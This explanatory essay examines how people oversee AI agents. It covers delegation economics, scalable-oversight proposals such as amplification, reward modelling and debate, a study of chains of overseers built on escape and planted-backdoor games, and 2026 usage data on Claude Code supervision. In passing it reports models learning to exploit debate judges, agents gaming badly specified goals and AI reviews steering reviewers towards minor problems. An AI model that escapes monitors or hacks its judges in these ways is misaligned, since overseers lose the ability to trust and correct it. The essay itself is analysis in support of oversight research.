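Closer supervision would give the board more real authority, but the engineers would have less reason to investigate options if they expected the board to overrule them. If the board knew the best option in half of cases and the share in which the engineers knew it fell to 60%, someone would know it in 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 80% of cases, down from 92%. The board might still prefer this if the engineers often wanted a different option than it did.

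The testers who approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had formal authority over every command but much less real authority. Asking for their approval again would not have given them more real authority unless they also learned more or paid more attention.

*Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2015) reports a survey of more than 1,000 chief executives and finance chiefs. Chief executives were less likely to share or delegate decisions about mergers and acquisitions than decisions about investment, borrowing or payments to shareholders. They delegated more in large or complex companies, and less when they knew a lot about the project. So leaders seem to keep some of the decisions whose results are hardest to judge, and to delegate those they know least about.

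Trust also affects how much managers delegate. For *The Organization of Firms across Countries* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen collected data on almost 4,000 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Companies with headquarters in regions where trust was higher gave their plant managers more control over investment, hiring, products and sales. This fits Ouchi's idea that trust can replace measurement. But neither survey shows whether the people with more control made good decisions.

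### Asking only about the hard cases

A manager can supervise more people if those people ask for help only with problems they can't solve. Luis Garicano modelled this arrangement in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Workers learn to deal with common problems and pass the rest up to people who specialise in rarer ones. Teaching workers more costs the company more, but it reduces the time specialists spend answering questions.

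Suppose each member of the support staff gets 40 refund requests a day and can handle 95% of them. The other two go to a manager, who spends ten minutes on each. In 6 hours and 40 minutes, the manager can handle 40 requests, which is enough to support 20 staff. If training halves the share of requests that staff pass on, the manager can support 40 staff.

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) provides evidence for this account. Companies gave workers and plant managers more autonomy when technology made information easier for them to get. Technology that made communication easier reduced their autonomy, presumably because asking the boss took less effort.

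Management by exception, which AI companies also use to supervise agents, works only if people recognise the problems they can't solve. A support worker who doesn't realise that gift cards make a refund unusual will treat it as routine, and the manager will never see it. The AI judges that could ask to see hidden parts of a record seemed to have the same weakness.

Garicano's model also puts the people with the rarest knowledge at the top. But an AI agent may know far more about code than its supervisor does, and then there's little point in passing a difficult programming problem up. The supervisor is more useful for questions about what the company wants, such as whether a customer who paid with a gift card should get a cash refund.

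### How far does the comparison with employees hold?

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), legal scholar Noam Kolt takes the comparison with human delegation seriously but argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. In one of Kolt's examples, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't say which methods are acceptable or when the agent should ask for consent. A person hired for the job would also need guidance, but would probably have some idea of what the employer would tolerate.

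*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) contrasts employees with AI agents. Employees learn an organisation's purposes through training, shared experience and conversation. A manager can ask them "do you see why this matters?" and correct a misunderstanding. The paper argues that an AI agent has no professional upbringing or unwritten organisational knowledge to draw on, and that a conversation may not change how it behaves afterwards.

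This seems partly right. AI models learn a lot about professional norms from human writing, and developers train them further to follow particular values. That training at least roughly resembles the way Ouchi's hospitals and laboratories shape their staff. An agent is more likely to lack local knowledge, such as a promise the furniture company made to a supplier last spring. The agent may also explain a rule perfectly and then fail to follow it.

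Baum and colleagues propose that the principal write down the relevant rules, limits and values before the agent starts, along with the conditions under which it must ask for help. After the work, the principal inspects the logs and improves the instructions. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group, who would save no time if every reply needed approval. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test it. But people will leave things out of these instructions for the same reason that nobody thought to mention gift cards in the refund button's specification. Inspecting the logs gives them another chance to catch omissions, but only if someone recognises the problem.

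#### Missing incentives

Employees also have careers to think about. The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers restrain themselves partly because their future wages depend on their reputation. An AI agent has no wages or next job, though the company that developed it has a reputation to protect.

Managers may also have less to restrain when they delegate to AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although an agent may still exploit a badly specified goal. An agent also has no obvious reason to become discouraged when someone overrules it. If overruling doesn't discourage agents, the drawback of close supervision in Aghion and Tirole's model would largely disappear, though supervision would still take the supervisor's time.

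An agent may instead be too willing to obey. Management theorists call the range of orders that someone carries out without question a "zone of indifference". Tomašev and colleagues warn that a wide zone is dangerous when agents delegate to other agents, because each may pass on a misunderstanding without challenging it. An engineer told to shorten the refund window might ask whether the law allows it, but in a chain of three agents, each might assume that another had already checked.

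#### Many copies of one worker

Ten employees make partly different mistakes, so some may catch what others miss, but ten copies of one model are likely to miss most of the same errors. If the correlation between their errors were 0.9, ten copies would be equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent votes. If a company has copies of one model do the work, review it and supervise the reviewers, its three layers of management may provide little more checking than one.

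Models are easier to select than employees because they can be copied. An employer can't give a job candidate thousands of tasks before hiring them, but can give them to a model, and the results apply to every identical copy. A model could make the 153 decisions needed to distinguish a fairly good strategist from a guesser in an afternoon rather than over a career. This works only if the test uses past decisions whose results are known but that the model hasn't already seen, and if the model behaves the same way at work as in the test.

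#### Complete records

A warehouse foreman sees only part of what each worker does, while a company can store every command that an AI agent runs. In Eisenhardt's terms, information about behaviour has become much cheaper to buy. This makes behaviour checks practical for many more jobs, particularly where the company can write clear rules. For example, a program could search every session for a refund larger than the original payment.

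Records are less useful where nobody knows which behaviour is right. A complete film of Ouchi's research laboratory wouldn't show which experiments would lead to a valuable discovery. Monitoring can also change the work. Ouchi warned that close measurement can make employees resentful and merely compliant, so that they need even more supervision. An AI agent may not resent a monitor, but training it against one can make the record less informative, as Google found when it accidentally penalised written reasoning.

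The speed of AI agents also shortens Jaques's time-span, but only for some kinds of work. The manager of the slow invoice clerk needed four weeks, or about 600 invoices, to be sure that something was wrong. An agent that checked 3,000 invoices a day would produce the same evidence in a fifth of a day, so the company could notice a problem much sooner if someone looked that often. But an agent that wrote the payments strategy in a minute would not shorten the five years it takes to learn whether payments became cheaper.

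## Can a large judgement be built from small ones?

If an AI agent can write a payments strategy in a minute and build the system in a week, people will face more judgements that are too large for them. Someone who can't tell whether the whole payments system is sound may still be able to tell whether one refund went to the right card. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI whose work people couldn't judge unaided. Three well-known proposals, all from 2018, try to build the large judgement out of smaller ones.

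### Three ways to divide a judgement

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transport system. Training an AI model on the results of such choices would take about ten years per example. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) propose a method called iterated amplification. A person divides the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly. Copies of the model answer these, and the person combines the answers into a verdict. Developers then train the model to give that verdict directly.

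At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. Once it has learned to answer those questions, the person can use its answers to work out slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. The person never has to understand the whole design, but they do decide how to divide each question and how to weigh the answers. The model learns the person's values from these decisions, such as how they trade delay against money.

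Christiano and colleagues tested the training on five puzzles, with a short program in place of the person. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated, say, 40 times. The program turned this into two questions about 20 shuffles. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So the training can work when someone already knows how to divide the question. The puzzles didn't test whether people can divide real questions this well.

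*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which a person judges finished work with the help of AI assistants. Its example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so one assistant summarises the plot, another checks the grammar and another describes how the characters develop. Developers train each assistant in the same way, on judgements that people can make alone or with help from simpler assistants.

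The list of things to check has to be complete, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. If no assistant looks at how customers paid, the gift-card fault in the refund button will get through. Leike and colleagues suggest one agent could propose the list and another could look for omissions. They expect the person's contribution to become more abstract as the assistants improve and take over more of the details. They compare the arrangement to a company in which the person is involved at every level, teaching employees their jobs, teaching managers to evaluate employees, and instructing the chief executive. They leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants would grow into larger mistakes by the agents those assistants help train.

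The third proposal is debate. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents argue in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded only for winning. In one of the paper's examples, the agents debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to compare every destination, because each agent has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's choice.

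A debate can settle a very large question in few steps if the agents keep narrowing it. Suppose an agent states the total of 1,048,576 refunds, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The agent gives a total for each half of the list, the opponent picks the half whose total is false, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds they disagree about one refund, so the judge only has to add 20 pairs of numbers and look up one payment.

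Irving and colleagues tried a simple version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Then two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The program arguing for the right digit won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to commit to a digit in advance, and 74.4% when the opponent didn't. The programs couldn't fake pixels, but an argument about a business plan contains few facts that can't be faked.

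The three methods put the person at different levels:

| Method | What the person does | Level of the person's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Divides a question and combines the answers | One small move at a time, at every level |
| Recursive reward modelling | Judges finished work using assistants' reports | The whole piece of work |
| Debate | Decides who won after the argument has narrowed | One disputed claim, usually near the bottom |

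Debate requires the least knowledge from the judge. An amateur can see who won a game of Go without being able to say which moves were mistakes. But a debate follows a single line of argument, and many decisions depend on weighing several. Irving and colleagues note that narrowing to one line works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, as refunds do, and may not work otherwise. Judges may also favour whichever agent tells them what they already believe. The furniture company's owners could use a debate to check the forecast cost of building payments in-house, but it would help them much less in deciding how much independence from the provider is worth.

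### What a book loses on the way up

OpenAI tested divided judgement on a larger task, summarizing novels. Checking a summary of a novel requires reading the novel, and *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) estimated that collecting human judgements this way would cost more than 50 times as much as its own method.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary was left, usually after four rounds. People wrote examples and chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers trained the model on those choices. Each person compared a summary only with the text it was made from, which was either a passage of the book or a set of earlier summaries, so nobody had to read a whole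 book to help train the model.

In the final test, 40 popular books from 2020 each had two readers, who wrote their own summaries and rated the model's and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. Some human summaries got these scores too, but the human ones were much better on average. When two raters compared the model's summaries, they agreed almost 80% of the time on which was better, so the low scores weren't just a matter of taste.

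The summaries of whole books scored lower than those at any single stage of the process. Wu and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors. If every round kept 80% of what mattered, four rounds would keep 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A judge who checked the final summary only against the summaries below it wouldn't notice the loss, because it could match them faithfully and still describe the book poorly.

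Some of the loss would remain even if every summary were faithful to its passage. A clue in a detective story looks trivial until the last chapter. Resentment between two characters may build up through details too small for any chapter summary. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that the request was for a dance. The problem is much like that of the refund button that sends pounds to a bank module that works in pence, where each part looks fine on its own.

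Judgements at the higher stages added little. A model trained on only the first dozen or so passages and one summary of them did about as well on whole books as a model trained on every stage. Wu and colleagues weren't sure why. One possibility is that people were judging summaries of confused or contradictory text and couldn't look up the original. Wu and colleagues thought access to the original might have helped, which fits the later finding that AI judges recover most of their lost verdicts when they can see hidden details again.

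GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they would probably understand the dance. The people who check them still can't read everything and depend on summaries.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

In the debate about refunds, the opponent could always pick the false half because it could add up the refunds itself. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports what happens when the opponent can't pick out the false half. The researchers ran debates between people on physics questions with surprising answers, with judges who knew less physics. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive. The researchers then accepted only people who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

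The researchers blocked several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as vague wording and changing the subject, but one problem remained. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew which step was at fault. The researchers called this an obfuscated argument.

An example from cryptography shows how this is possible. Quick tests can show that the product of two huge secret primes isn't prime, even though nobody can factor it. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could always tell which one could also find the factors. So the opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might learn to distrust this argument. But they found similar arguments for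 all the physics questions they studied, and those looked much more like honest ones.

The debater picks a supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and then defends each of these two claims in the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, each round doubles the number of claims, and exactly one is always false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, so a judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

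A judge who refused every argument too long to check, as Christiano had suggested for programs that a buyer can't follow, would also refuse honest arguments, which can be just as long. In the physics debates, the researchers had written out less than half of one honest argument, and it already had about 30 claims. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

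Experts often can't give a short argument for their judgements because their confidence comes from experience. An engineer who has seen ten payments systems fail may be right that the eleventh will fail too, but be unable to lay out the reasons in steps a board could check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may work only for arguments that are short enough to search for errors or robust enough to tolerate a few. Amplification has the same weakness, since a person can divide a question into parts the model can't answer, and the combined answer may look no different from a good one.

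### Estimating the chance of a mistake

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to make the debaters write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that an honest debater can then win without an infeasible amount of computation. For software, however, the author would have to explain every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. That gives up the main attraction of debate, that most of the argument never has to be written.

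Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the short debate and changed the opponent's job. One AI model, the prover, divides its claim into a few smaller claims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false one. It only says how likely each is to be true, alone and in combination. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until a person can check what is left. In the last round the prover earns

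reward = *s* × (*v* − *p*)

where *p* is the estimated probability, *v* is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not, and *s* is +1 if the prover said the estimate was too low and −1 if it said too high. (It can also accept the estimate, which earns nothing.) Earlier rounds work the same way, but compare each estimate with the ones that follow it.

Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither it nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Saying the estimate is too high also gains nothing on average. The estimator can still say that one of the ten is certainly false, which is enough to reject the argument, so the prover no longer benefits from a mistake that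 neither model can locate.

The cost falls on honest arguments. The estimator can also give low probabilities to claims that are true, and an honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument doesn't depend too delicately on any of them. The paper calls an argument ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all four of its supporting claims, ρ is 4, because four separate 1% risks can add up to 4%. If all four are true but any three would be enough, ρ is 2, because two have to fail together.

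This small difference grows quickly with depth. If an argument divides each claim into four and repeats this for five levels, it has 1,024 claims at the bottom. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ⁶, which is 1/64 if ρ is 2 and 1/4,096 if ρ is 4. The estimator's errors have to be smaller than this reward, or they can hide it, and the computing needed grows with the square of the precision. So the argument that needs every claim, where ρ is 4, takes about 4,000 times as much computing as one where ρ is 2.

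A single error can often make a large project fail. One mismatch between pounds and pence can make the payments system pay out the wrong amounts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that whoever writes a code change could supply so many tests that the case for the change doesn't depend on any one of them. Running the new system alongside the old provider for a month would help for the same reason, because matching totals are evidence about all the parts together.

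The guarantee for honest provers also assumes that the prover can answer every claim it makes. If it can't, or if its argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a correct answer. The protocol is safer against wrong arguments, because the estimator can win against them on average, whether or not they are stable, with computing roughly comparable to the prover's. The theoretical bound on that computing, though, grows at least eightfold with each extra claim in a division, so the divisions have to be small. Both results also require the person who judges the final, smallest claim to answer correctly.

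These results are theorems, and the paper reports no experiments. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how that version defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The corrected version describes the method as mitigating the problem of obfuscated arguments, which seems fairer than the title's "avoiding".

### Do AI helpers make people better judges?

Most experiments have tested simpler kinds of help. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. The researchers also saw signs that the models could recognise some poor answers but not explain what was wrong with them. This limits how much a critic can help a human judge, much as an obfuscated argument does.

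Early results for debate were mixed. In trials where people answered questions about long stories after one or two rounds of argument, the debates didn't significantly improve their accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used the same set of questions but let judges question the debaters and decide when to stop. The debaters were people who could quote from the story, which the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single expert who might be lying. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that AI judges also did better when the debaters were models trained to win, but not when a single adviser was trained to be persuasive.

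In all these story experiments, the debaters had read something that the judge hadn't. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat a single adviser throughout. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. A reviewer of the payments system usually has the same information as the debaters, since all the code is available and the difficulty is understanding it. The story experiments therefore probably make debate look more useful for this kind of work than it is.

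Later trials have used harder settings. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19, and those who read a debate between two AI advisers were more accurate than those who heard from only one. In the experiment with 29 code reviewers, by contrast, the AI-written review had no opponent to point out that it was focusing on the wrong problems. It drew attention to minor problems and didn't help people find serious ones.

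Training may also make a judge unreliable even if it worked at the start. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, a research update from July 2026, reports that reinforcement learning made the models' answers more accurate but also taught them to exploit the judge. This is a usual problem when a check becomes a training target, and having an opposing debater evidently doesn't remove it.

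### How many overseers should there be?

People could also supervise a very capable model through a chain of weaker ones. A model they trust oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often such a chain would succeed in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini":

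- **Mafia:** five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them.
- **Debate:** a judge has to pick the right answer after two debaters have argued.
- **Backdoor Code:** a reviewer looks for a hidden fault that another model has planted in a program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model decides what happens.

From the results, each model got one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. These were Elo ratings, as in chess, for which

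P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

where *H* and *G* are the two ratings. A Houdini rated 400 points higher wins ten games out of eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared the ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able to play at all, rises in a straight line, and flattens again once no better play is possible.

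The lines differed between games. In Debate, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters weren't any more persuasive, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attacker more than the reviewer, mostly because stronger models more often planted a fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

A chain of *n* overseers divides the gap in ability into *n* smaller gaps, but every link has to hold. If ability helps both sides equally, the chance of success simplifies to

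P(*n*) = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *a*)/400))]ⁿ

where *D* is the gap between the first trusted model and the final one, and *a* is the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. Some examples show how much depends on *a*:

| Gap *D* | Guard's advantage *a* | Success with one overseer | Best number of overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9% | 1 (two would give 6%) |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 2 (58%) |
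| 1,200 | 400 | 1% | 6 (19%) |

When the game favours the Guard, extra overseers can help a great deal, and the best number of overseers rises with the gap, but even the best chain in the last row fails four times out of five. Otherwise, extra overseers only add points where the chain can fail.

Using the lines from their games, Engels and colleagues estimated that the best success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's rate is only 1.7 percentage points above what a judge would get by tossing a coin. The best number of overseers grew with the gap in every game except Backdoor Code, where two were best for a certain range of gaps and one was best beyond it.

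The researchers played only single rounds of oversight and calculated the results for chains, so nobody has tested a whole chain. The calculation treats the links as independent, although a flaw that the first overseer misses could affect every later model. The models misbehaved because they were instructed to, and they are now old. I would put little weight on a figure such as 13.5%. The conclusion more likely to hold is that a chain is worth lengthening only when each overseer has the advantage over an equally capable opponent, since this follows from multiplying the links' probabilities of success.

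The number of overseers in a chain is separate from the level of the task. The furniture company could have a person check one model, which checks a second, which checks a third, all on single refund commands. That would be three layers of oversight at one level. If one manager instead checked a command, the refund button, the payments system and the strategy, that would be one layer at four levels. Recursive reward modelling tends to mix the two, because its weaker assistants also judge narrower parts of the work.

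So even if the company knows the best number of layers, it still has to decide which level its people should judge. Six well-chosen overseers might catch nearly every command that sends money to the wrong card. But if all six check the commands against the button's specification, they will approve every refund that turns a gift card into cash.

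## At which level do people oversee AI agents today?

Someone at the furniture company who supervises a coding agent can approve commands, read finished code or argue about plans, but doesn't have time for all three. Usage records from 2026 show how real users divide their attention. Most of the records concern software, where people use AI agents most.

### Who makes the decisions?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people worked with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to either the user or Claude. It also classed each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people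 made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Suppose an employee asks Claude to add a refund button to the support screen and says the work is finished when a test refund reaches the right card. The employee has made two planning decisions. Claude makes an execution decision when it chooses which files to edit. If Claude also decides, without being asked, to allow only one refund per order, it has made a planning decision too.

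The shares count all decisions equally, so a user who makes most of the planning decisions may still leave the most important one to Claude. The shares also measure who made the decisions, not who checked them. A user who leaves all the coding to Claude might read every line afterwards or none. Reading everything would take a while, because a typical session has about four prompts, each leading to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output.

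Most of these planning decisions probably concern a feature or a small project. For example, when someone asks for a refund button, the company has already chosen to build its own payments system.

### Knowing the subject

The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. By this standard, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when it gets a month-end case wrong.

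Experts delegated more work per instruction. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Part of this gap exists because experts do different work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the version of Claude, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

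Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, the rate was 15% for experts and 4% for novices. A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else.

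These results suggest that a supervisor gains more from understanding what the work is for than from being able to write the code. But the expertise and success ratings came from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. Users who ask for more tests also create more of the evidence that counts as success. And Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the code afterwards, so a refund button that passed its tests would count as a verified success even if it later paid out cash for gift cards.

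### Approving commands and rejecting plans

According to usage data Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests for single commands but rejected 39% of plans for whole tasks.

Many users had also chosen to see fewer permission requests. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without one. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off.

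Anthropic then made its automated check the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, starting on 14 August. It cited these habits and other evidence, including the experiment in which testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when a change could seriously affect a live system, but for ordinary work the default now leaves single steps to software.

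The high rejection rate for plans shows that users engage with them. Someone who clicked "approve" out of habit wouldn't turn down two plans in five. But it doesn't show that they turn down the right ones. The rejection rate is

*R* = *b* · *d* + (1 − *b*) · *f*

where *b* is the share of plans that are bad, *d* is the share of bad plans that the user rejects, and *f* is the share of good plans that the user rejects. Suppose 30 plans in 100 are bad. A user who rejects all 30 and 9 of the good ones has a rejection rate of 39%. A user who rejects 39 plans at random has the same rate, but turns down only about 12 of the bad plans and approves the other 18.

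A rejection can also mean that the user has changed their mind or wants more detail. People who ask to see a plan first presumably intend to read it, but people who get a permission request in the middle of a job may not intend to read the request.

The 3% rejection rate for commands is just as ambiguous by itself, because it would be about right if 3% of the commands were unsafe. It looks worrying only because of the experiment with planted commands. A similar test for plans would insert a known flaw, such as a migration that deletes the old refunds before copying them, and count how many users noticed. Without such a test, the experiments on research proposals are a reason for caution, because experts' ratings hardly predicted which ideas would work.

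### Approving less and interrupting more

Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between one prompt and its next stop. If each session had four turns, newer users would interrupt Claude in roughly one session in five and experienced users in roughly one in three.

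Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, especially since someone who approves each action can refuse the next one and has little need to interrupt. Anthropic also mentions other possible causes, namely that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default at the time pushed newcomers towards approving every action.

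The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day, which is more than most people who try a new tool.

People also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

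Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, the most common reason, and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. This is management by exception, and it lets users make decisions about goals and methods without watching every command, as long as Claude recognises when a question is worth asking.

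Companies that build their own agents on Claude seem to supervise simple work more closely than complex work. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that made the estimates sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The difference makes sense, since people don't want to approve thousands of steps. But it also means people look at a smaller share of the steps in tasks whose individual steps are hardest to understand.

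### Does anyone still read the code?

The finished feature is a level between the plan and the single command, and traditionally a colleague reads its code before it is added to the project. Osmani, a software engineer, writes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that most software work now consists of handing an agent a bounded task with a clear definition of "done". People then increasingly rely on evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests and screenshots.

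*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measures how much human review remains in open-source AI projects, to support a proposal to audit whether developers understand their own work. The study covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, and in the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026.

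A merged change counted as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. For the reviewed changes, Bodkin and colleagues also counted the comments people left on specific lines. They looked separately at 42 "fleet" accounts, which each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, probably with automation.

| Type of change | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
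|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Most changes from ordinary accounts still get a review, but reviewers write about half as many comments per thousand lines. This drop comes more from larger changes than from fewer comments per change. In the monthly figures for changes with no detected AI use, the average reviewed change grew by over 60%, from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in the second quarter of 2026, while the number of comments on it fell by only about a fifth, from about 1.45 to 1.13. This resembles the pattern at the company that held review meetings of similar length for changes of very different sizes.

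Some of the differences depend on a few busy projects. The gap between changes with and without detected AI use disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of changes. People also reviewed a larger share of changes from high-volume accounts in the 332 projects that were active in every quarter (44% in June 2026). The fall in comments depends less on which projects are included, since it was almost as large in those 332.

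Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only when a tool left a trace, such as a signature in the change's history. They found traces in 17% of changes by the end of the study, and the true share must be higher. The "no AI use detected" group therefore probably contains a lot of AI-written code, which makes it a poor comparison. The line counts also include automatically generated files that nobody needs to read.

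Fewer comments could mean that reviewers paid less attention, but authors may also have fixed the obvious problems with an AI reviewer before a colleague saw the code, or the code may have been better to begin with. A reviewer can also read carefully and approve without commenting. The study didn't track which changes caused problems later, and even in older projects with human authors, the link between review and later bugs was weak.

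If people read everything an agent produces, reading can become the slowest part of the work. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that coding agents greatly increased how much code developers produced but not how much software their companies released. Limited review time could explain this result, but so could slow testing or a shortage of good ideas.

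### Inside the AI companies

The companies that build AI agents are probably their heaviest users. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. A researcher who spent the whole workday watching one agent at a time would see less than a third of that work.

OpenAI's researchers still step in often on longer tasks. Over roughly the first half of 2026, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A model classified the tasks, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The figure suggests that people follow long tasks closely enough to redirect them, but it doesn't separate interventions that prevented serious errors from minor changes, such as to the colour of a chart.

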